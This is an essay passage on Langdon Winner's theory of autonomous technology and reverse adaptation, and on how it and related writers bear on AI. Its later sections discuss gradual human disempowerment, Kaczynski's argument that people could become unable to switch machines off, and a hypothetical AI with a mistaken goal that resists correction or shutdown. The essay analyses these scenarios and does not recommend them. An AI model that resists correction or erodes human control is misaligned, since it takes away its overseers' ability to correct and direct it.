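With a simple tool, people start from a purpose, choose a means, use it and judge the result by that purpose. Winner thought this sequence had become the exception, because hardly anyone now follows a large technical system from purpose to result. Most people meet it only at the end, as consumers, and have no say in its goals or design. Others meet it in the middle, as the staff who keep it running. At this middle stage, Winner found important cases of what he called reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means.

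Staff have to be fast, accurate and productive at work, for good reasons. But people who spend their days meeting such standards start to apply them to everything else, until speed and efficiency become goals in themselves. Winner's example is the speed-reading course, which teaches people to read more words per minute but leaves them no time to think about the book.

Meanwhile the original ends get less attention. Everyone favours health, comfort and mobility, so nobody discusses what these consist of, and people argue only about which method works best. In practice each end turns into a demand for particular equipment. The desire to get about becomes the desire to own a car. A car is useless without roads, fuel and mechanics, so the owner also comes to need these and to support their upkeep.

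The last step is measurement, because people judge how well a method works by what they can measure. Winner's example is the American college entrance tests, which were meant to find out what pupils had learned but came to determine what schools taught. The tests were scored by machine, so they could measure only what a pupil could show by marking squares in pencil for four hours. Because so much depended on the scores, pupils in their last year of school spent much of their time practising, and teachers taught what the tests covered. Writing was not covered, and an official of the testing organization reported that, according to teachers, schools would not value writing unless the College Board required it.

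The College Board eventually responded by adding a compulsory essay to its main test, the SAT, in 2005. It made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most pupils in 2021. The people in charge could therefore change the test, and did so more than once. But pupils then practised for the essay, adapting to it as they had to the old test. Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, found that longer essays tended to get higher marks, so pupils who learned this had a reason to write at length whether or not they had much to say.

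People can change their ends to suit a means without losing anything. Someone who buys a piano to furnish a room may come to love playing it, and Winner gives no rule for telling this apart from reverse adaptation. His example of the tests is persuasive because the teachers still thought pupils should learn to write and could see that the test was displacing writing. When nobody can point to such an earlier purpose, reverse adaptation is very hard to distinguish from a change of mind.

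### Markets, politics and needs

Winner then applied the idea to whole organizations. Large technical systems are expensive, take years to build and depend on one another, so the people who run them have to plan far ahead. Customers, voters and legislators who can make up their own minds put those plans at risk, so it is safer to influence them.

Winner took his account of markets from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. A firm can buy up its suppliers or outlets, grow large enough to dictate prices to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. In politics, Winner pointed to the railroads, oil companies and public utilities that had gained control of the agencies meant to regulate them. When an organization has finished its original job, its leaders look for a new one. NASA, for example, had landed men on the moon, and its officials now proposed a space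 shuttle, flights to Mars and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought the same argument lay behind all these projects, that the aerospace team must not break up.

Firms also use advertising to make people want what the factories can already produce. Winner objected that such wants are not autonomous, though he refused to call them false, since people really feel them. He granted that people's needs have always depended on their society, and claimed only that deliberate manipulation had greatly increased. His clearest example was the electricity companies of the 1970s, which spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

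In these stories Winner often writes as if "the system" itself looked for a mission or discovered a crisis, although he explains that he means organizations with people "fully present, acting, and thinking". Told in terms of those people, the NASA story is about officials and contractors who want to keep their programmes, and someone asking "Who governs?" could tell it just as well. Asking "What governs?" adds something only if people with different politics would end up doing much the same when running the same system.

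The American telephone network, one of Winner's own examples of a system that people must support, is a partial test of his account. AT&T spent years fighting a government antitrust suit and lobbying to protect its monopoly, but it still had to give up its local telephone companies in 1984. Callers depended on the telephone as much as before, though, and the new companies had to keep the network connected whatever they thought of one another, which is the sort of constraint Winner had in mind. The case is evidence against any law that large systems always control the politics around them, but Winner claimed only a growing tendency. He suggested testing this claim by working out how much federal and consumer spending fits his account and how much fits the traditional one, but he did not carry out the test.

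Mumford and Ellul expected technical systems to merge under the control of a single centre, the state. Winner thought instead that several large organizations, each able to defend its own position, would be inclined to resist the final merger and strong enough to do so. If he is right, the megamachine describes a country mobilized for war better than one at peace.

### Dismantling in order to learn

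Winner was unimpressed by most remedies. Mumford had suggested a return to small-scale crafts, but Winner thought the world that gave those crafts their meaning had vanished. He proposed instead that technologies should be intelligible to people who aren't experts, easy to alter and unlikely to make people dependent, and that those who will live with them should take part in designing them. But he admitted that such proposals seemed unrealistic, because existing technologies are already established and nobody knows how to get from them to better ones.

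Winner therefore proposed "epistemological Luddism", which meant taking a system apart, or disconnecting it for a while, to learn what it had been doing for people and to them. He ruled out sledgehammers and anything that would endanger people. A group might agree to give up cars, television or the telephone for a time, carefully record what they missed, and then decide whether to take the technology back, and on what terms. Reformers in a factory or a school could disconnect one crucial link and study the confusion that followed. He thought the most significant experiments would only require people to stop repairing systems that were breaking down.

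An accident had already shown what the method might produce. In February 1975 a fire at a telephone exchange left part of Manhattan without telephones for about three weeks. The researchers Alan Wurtzel and Colin Turner questioned residents afterwards. Many had felt isolated, but many also said that life had been less hectic. Winner wanted this kind of knowledge, which is hard to get while the telephones are working.

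Telephones are an easy case, though. Winner lists centralized water supplies, power and sewers among the failing systems that society props up, and letting these decay would break his own rule against endangering anyone. His method suits systems that people can do without for a month, but it is much less useful for the ones they depend on most, which also best fit his theory.

### The constructivist objection

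In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker offered a rival account, in which groups of people shape an artefact at every stage of its development. Their best-known example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders saw it only as dangerous. The air tyre appeared in the late 1880s to counter vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders began to win races on it. By the end of the century most groups had settled on a low bicycle with air tyres. Because each group had its own idea of a good bicycle, that design did not follow from any inner logic of the technology.

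If technology generally develops this way, it never escapes human control, and it only seems autonomous to people who look at the finished product. The objection badly damages Ellul's automatism, which depends on a single scale of efficiency. It does less damage to Winner, who had already welcomed the social explanation of technology in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) as a corrective to naive determinism, though he thought it was incomplete.

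Winner answered the constructivists in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). According to STS Infrastructures' summary, he accepted that technology is socially constructed. He objected that the constructivists said little about how an artefact affects people once it is in use, and that they dismissed the earlier scholars who had studied this. He also argued that a history of the groups that debated a design will leave out anyone too weak to join the debate. He thought that scholars who refuse to judge which designs are better for people drift into political indifference.

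The point about consequences is a good one and applies well to reverse adaptation. Pinch and Bijker explain how a design is settled, whereas Winner is mostly concerned with the people who arrive afterwards and adjust to it. A constructivist could write a fine history of how people designed the college entrance test and came to agree on it, but the pupils who took it twenty years later still had to practise marking squares.

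But the consequences have to be shown to be real, and Winner's own record on this is mixed. The most famous example in his 1980 essay is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Winner says the planner Robert Moses had them built low so that buses could not carry poor and black New Yorkers to the beaches. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, concluded that the story is counterfactual. Finding out whether the bridges kept anyone away from the beaches requires evidence about bus routes and passengers, beyond the bridges themselves.

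## Use of these ideas in arguments about AI

Winner was working at MIT, one of the main centres of AI research, when he published *Autonomous Technology*. In the preface he thanked several colleagues there for their comments, including the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions, and he was alarmed at how readily people confided in it. A prominent critic within the field, he argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. Weizenbaum also corresponded with Mumford.

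Winner wrote only briefly about AI. He quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who had argued that a programmer may set up an evolving system without understanding its limits, and so isn't fully aware of the results or fully responsible for them. Winner suspected that Minsky had only pleasant surprises in mind, such as brilliant games of draughts. He asked what would stop such a program from "developing a lethal edge", and answered that the programmer certainly would not.

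In discussing how people lose control of large organizations, Winner retells a story from the historian Barbara Tuchman. On 1 August 1914, hours after ordering the German army to mobilize, the Kaiser told his chief of staff, Moltke, to call off the attack in the west. Moltke replied that the plan had taken a year to prepare and could not be altered. Tuchman found evidence that the army could have stopped. The Kaiser had the authority to halt it but did not know enough to overrule Moltke. The directors of an AI company could be in the same position with a system they don't understand, even if they are free to switch it off.

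Ellul gave computers a much larger role. In *The Technological System* (1977), he argued that techniques had until recently developed largely separately in each field, and that computers were now joining them into a system. Air traffic control could keep in constant contact with every aircraft. Ministries that had guarded their files from one another would have to connect them, which might give the state a dossier on every citizen. But he was sure that computers would not replace people. He wrote that a computer solves problems, while a human decision cuts a Gordian knot and involves hopes and fears that a computer cannot take into account. He foresaw linked databases much better than programs that write and draw, and dismissed computer painting as a curiosity.

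### From Ellul to Bill Joy

One of Ellul's readers was Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995. The manifesto doesn't mention Ellul, but Kaczynski said he had been delighted to find his own thoughts in *The Technological Society*. The political theorist Sean Fleming, who studied Kaczynski's papers, identified Ellul as one of the manifesto's main sources.

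Kaczynski considered what would happen if computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people. He thought people would accept more and more of the machines' decisions because these gave better results, without anyone deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If a small elite kept control of the machines instead, it would no longer need the rest of the population.

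The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted this passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it there and learned only afterwards that Kaczynski had written it. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in the reasoning, and he quoted the passage in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. Joy mainly feared things that could copy themselves, such as engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots. He proposed that people give up some lines of research.

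Ellul therefore influenced Joy indirectly, through Kaczynski and then Kurzweil. In his remedy, Joy assumes that people can refuse a technology they know how to build, which Ellul had denied in his second chapter. Neither Kaczynski's manifesto nor Joy's article mentions Jünger.

### Medical scribes and sign language

The English novelist and essayist Paul Kingsnorth draws on Mumford and Ellul in *Against the Machine* (2025). His "Machine" is the combination of technology, money and state power, together with the belief in progress that justifies it. Kingsnorth, who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, takes seriously the possibility that engineers building AI are giving a body to some spiritual power. His faith is harder to separate from his argument than Ellul's was, because no observation of an AI system would show whether it contains a spirit.

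In *Totalitarian Technics*, Brosnahan (2025) applies Mumford's idea of the megamachine to AI scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and summarize it. He combines it with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist's theory that the left half of the brain attends to the world narrowly and in fragments. Brosnahan worries that scribes build this kind of attention into medicine and turn doctors into operators. He traces a philosophical lineage from Plato through Heidegger to recent French writers on technology, but does not include Jünger.

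Brosnahan's most useful question is what happens to the time an AI scribe saves. Doctors might spend it on their patients, or their employers might fill it with more appointments. A hospital could find out by comparing the length and number of appointments before and after it buys the software. His use of the megamachine is less convincing, because Mumford meant an organization under central command, whereas hospitals and practices each decide whether to buy a scribe.

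Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, use Ellul's later books to criticize AI tools that translate sign language. Signers convey meaning with their faces, gaze and rhythm as well as their hands, and a program may classify a colloquial or regional sign as a mistake. Deaf people may then simplify their signing until the program can recognize it, which is a good example of what Winner called reverse adaptation. Seron and Fynes also fear that authorities will consider the software sufficient and feel less responsible for teaching and maintaining sign language.

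These predictions are plausible, but Seron and Fynes support them mainly with philosophy and do not measure whether signers have changed how they sign. They also say that developers build the tools without any input from Deaf communities. If that is the problem, Winner's proposal that users take part in design might help. Ellul's theory gives less reason to expect that it would, because he thinks any version of the tool must reduce language to what a machine can process.

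### Losing control to competitors

The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of the older writers' thesis in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He complained that scholars mostly used the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss opponents. He thought determinists and constructivists could both be right, at different scales. A community may have a lot of freedom in how it uses a new device, but military and economic competition limits which choices survive in the long run.

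Dafoe is now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Agency over AI?*. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he responded to an old argument that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to go through it by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

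Dafoe shares the older writers' conclusion but explains it by competition, rather than by scarcity, as Jünger did, or by self-augmentation, as Ellul did. Ellul came closest to Dafoe when he wrote that a country under attack from propaganda can reply only with propaganda. Dafoe's explanation is easier to test, because it implies that refusals of a technology should last where it gives its users little advantage. The supersonic airliner fits this well. Congress could turn it down at little risk because countries without one lost hardly any money or military power.

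*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition of this kind could lead people to lose control of their own societies. Its argument resembles those of Jünger, Ellul, Mumford and Winner but does not borrow from them directly. It cites Dafoe's paper but none of these four writers.

Their argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they could not run without human participation. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms therefore make what people want to buy, and people can buy it because firms need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

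If AI systems do people's work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that insist on employing people will fall behind those that don't. As people's work matters less, firms and governments will be under less pressure to satisfy them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that efforts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, a state could tax AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

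*Gradual Disempowerment* is about machinery that no longer needs human workers. Its argument is closest to Mumford's, because it explains why withdrawing from the megamachine, or a strike like the one at Thebes, might stop being effective. It conflicts with Jünger's view that machinery always demands more human labour. If he were right, people would be overworked, but they would keep the power to stop work. Winner's example also differs, because his hotel clerk is hurried along by a fast computer but still has a job.

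The best existing evidence for the argument comes from states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that established institutions can survive when the state no longer depends on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so it is only a partial test.

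*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment or a political revolt could interrupt it. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the danger from AI on an economy that pursues endless growth. They sound like Jünger when they argue that a more efficient factory leads people to produce and consume more. But Jünger thought it made no difference who controlled the apparatus, whereas they think an economy that capped resource use and treated AI as a commons would greatly reduce the danger.

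### Machines with goals of their own

Another argument about AI concerns the system's own goals. If a developer trains a very capable system and gets its goal slightly wrong, the system may resist correction, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal. This could happen even to a company with no competitors. Making every AI system obedient would solve this problem but would not stop firms from replacing people with obedient systems, as Kulveit and colleagues point out.

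The four writers offer little help with this argument, mainly because they were explaining how technology could escape control without having any aims. Winner discussed stories about living machines, such as E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", and concluded that the life in the machine is human life that people have transferred to it. He said the mistake of vulgar science fiction is to suppose that this life arises spontaneously. This is a good reading of Forster, but it gives no reason to expect a trained system to have one goal and not another.

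Seron and Fynes cite Ellul's view that a computer cannot be truly intelligent because it has no imagination, desires or fears. Computers can now do some of what he thought they couldn't. In a 2024 experiment that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Porter and Machery found that readers could not tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more highly. This doesn't settle whether such a system desires anything, but the argument about goals doesn't depend on desire. A chess program, for example, chooses moves that defeat its opponent without wishing to win.

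The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Ellul had cited on the exhaustion of resources, is a better predecessor for this argument. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener warned that people who set a machine going and cannot interfere with it afterwards had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. The Minsky passage that Winner quoted belongs to the same debate, since Minsky was answering Arthur Samuel, who had published a reply to Wiener. Winner used the passage to ask who would be to blame, and did not discuss how a program might come to have the wrong purpose.

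### AI that builds AI

Jünger and Ellul both described technology that grows out of its own results, but people still made each invention. O'Neill and colleagues write that no previous technology has been able to accelerate its own development autonomously. AI could therefore fit the idea of self-expansion better than any technology the older writers knew.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. If AI takes over a share $s$ of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. For 26 per cent the factor is about 1.35, and for 90 per cent it would be 10. This calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead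 and the time people spend supervising Claude, but it shows that the work people still have to do limits the pace of research, even when it is only a tenth of the total.

Some of the remaining work is invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 7 October 2026, reported a test in which models tried to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

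These results are compatible, because a model can lead a great deal of research without matching the best human ideas. The models in Epoch AI's test fell far short of a step that people had just taken, even though they had much of the accumulated knowledge behind it. This is some evidence against Ellul's claim that the decisive step in an invention is easy once enough small improvements have accumulated. One task can't refute a theory about technique as a whole, and newer models may soon pass the same kind of test. In the autumn of 2026, though, AI was accelerating its own development but could not yet carry it on without people.

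### Anthropic's two decisions

Anthropic's case also tests whether a company can hold back a technology it can build. In 2023 it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on. Kaplan was describing almost exactly Dafoe's mechanism, from inside a company subject to it.

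This does not mean Anthropic had no choice. In November 2026, critics cited the decision as a reason to call Anthropic unsafe, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They evidently thought it could have decided otherwise. Anthropic might have lost customers and staff if it had paused, but nobody knows how many because it did not pause.

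In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, because it judged the model much better at hacking than earlier ones. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction is evidence against Ellul's automatism, since Anthropic had a more capable product and chose not to sell it to everyone. But it delayed general access to that class of model by only about two months, and it affected who could use the model and on what terms, not whether Anthropic built it. Competition may not explain the timing. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic could perhaps have waited longer without falling behind. The two decisions suggest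 that companies can control how they release a model but are much less willing to stop developing the next one.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI determines its own future, and compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation, habit and the need for reliability to slow the spread of AI to a similar pace. They think this leaves institutions time to adapt, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI systems. Jünger also expected workers to become supervisors of automatic machinery, but he saw this as a kind of servitude, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as how people stay in charge.

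They also doubt that competition always punishes caution, and the history of self-driving cars supports this doubt. Uber gave up its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after a serious accident in 2023, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. Caution was an advantage here because the injuries were visible and regulators could withdraw permits. The example is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, where each replacement of a person by a machine may be legal, profitable and popular.

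Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, and that AI companies can use their own models for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Anthropic's figures support the second point, since a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is far faster than the rebuilding of factories for electricity. But AI companies are among the easiest places to introduce AI, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly other employers will follow.

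Later in 2025, members of the two camps published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* about their points of agreement. They accepted that AI would remain a normal technology as long as it fell well short of doing everything people can do, and that a system without that limit would not be normal. They still disagreed about how soon anyone would build such a system.
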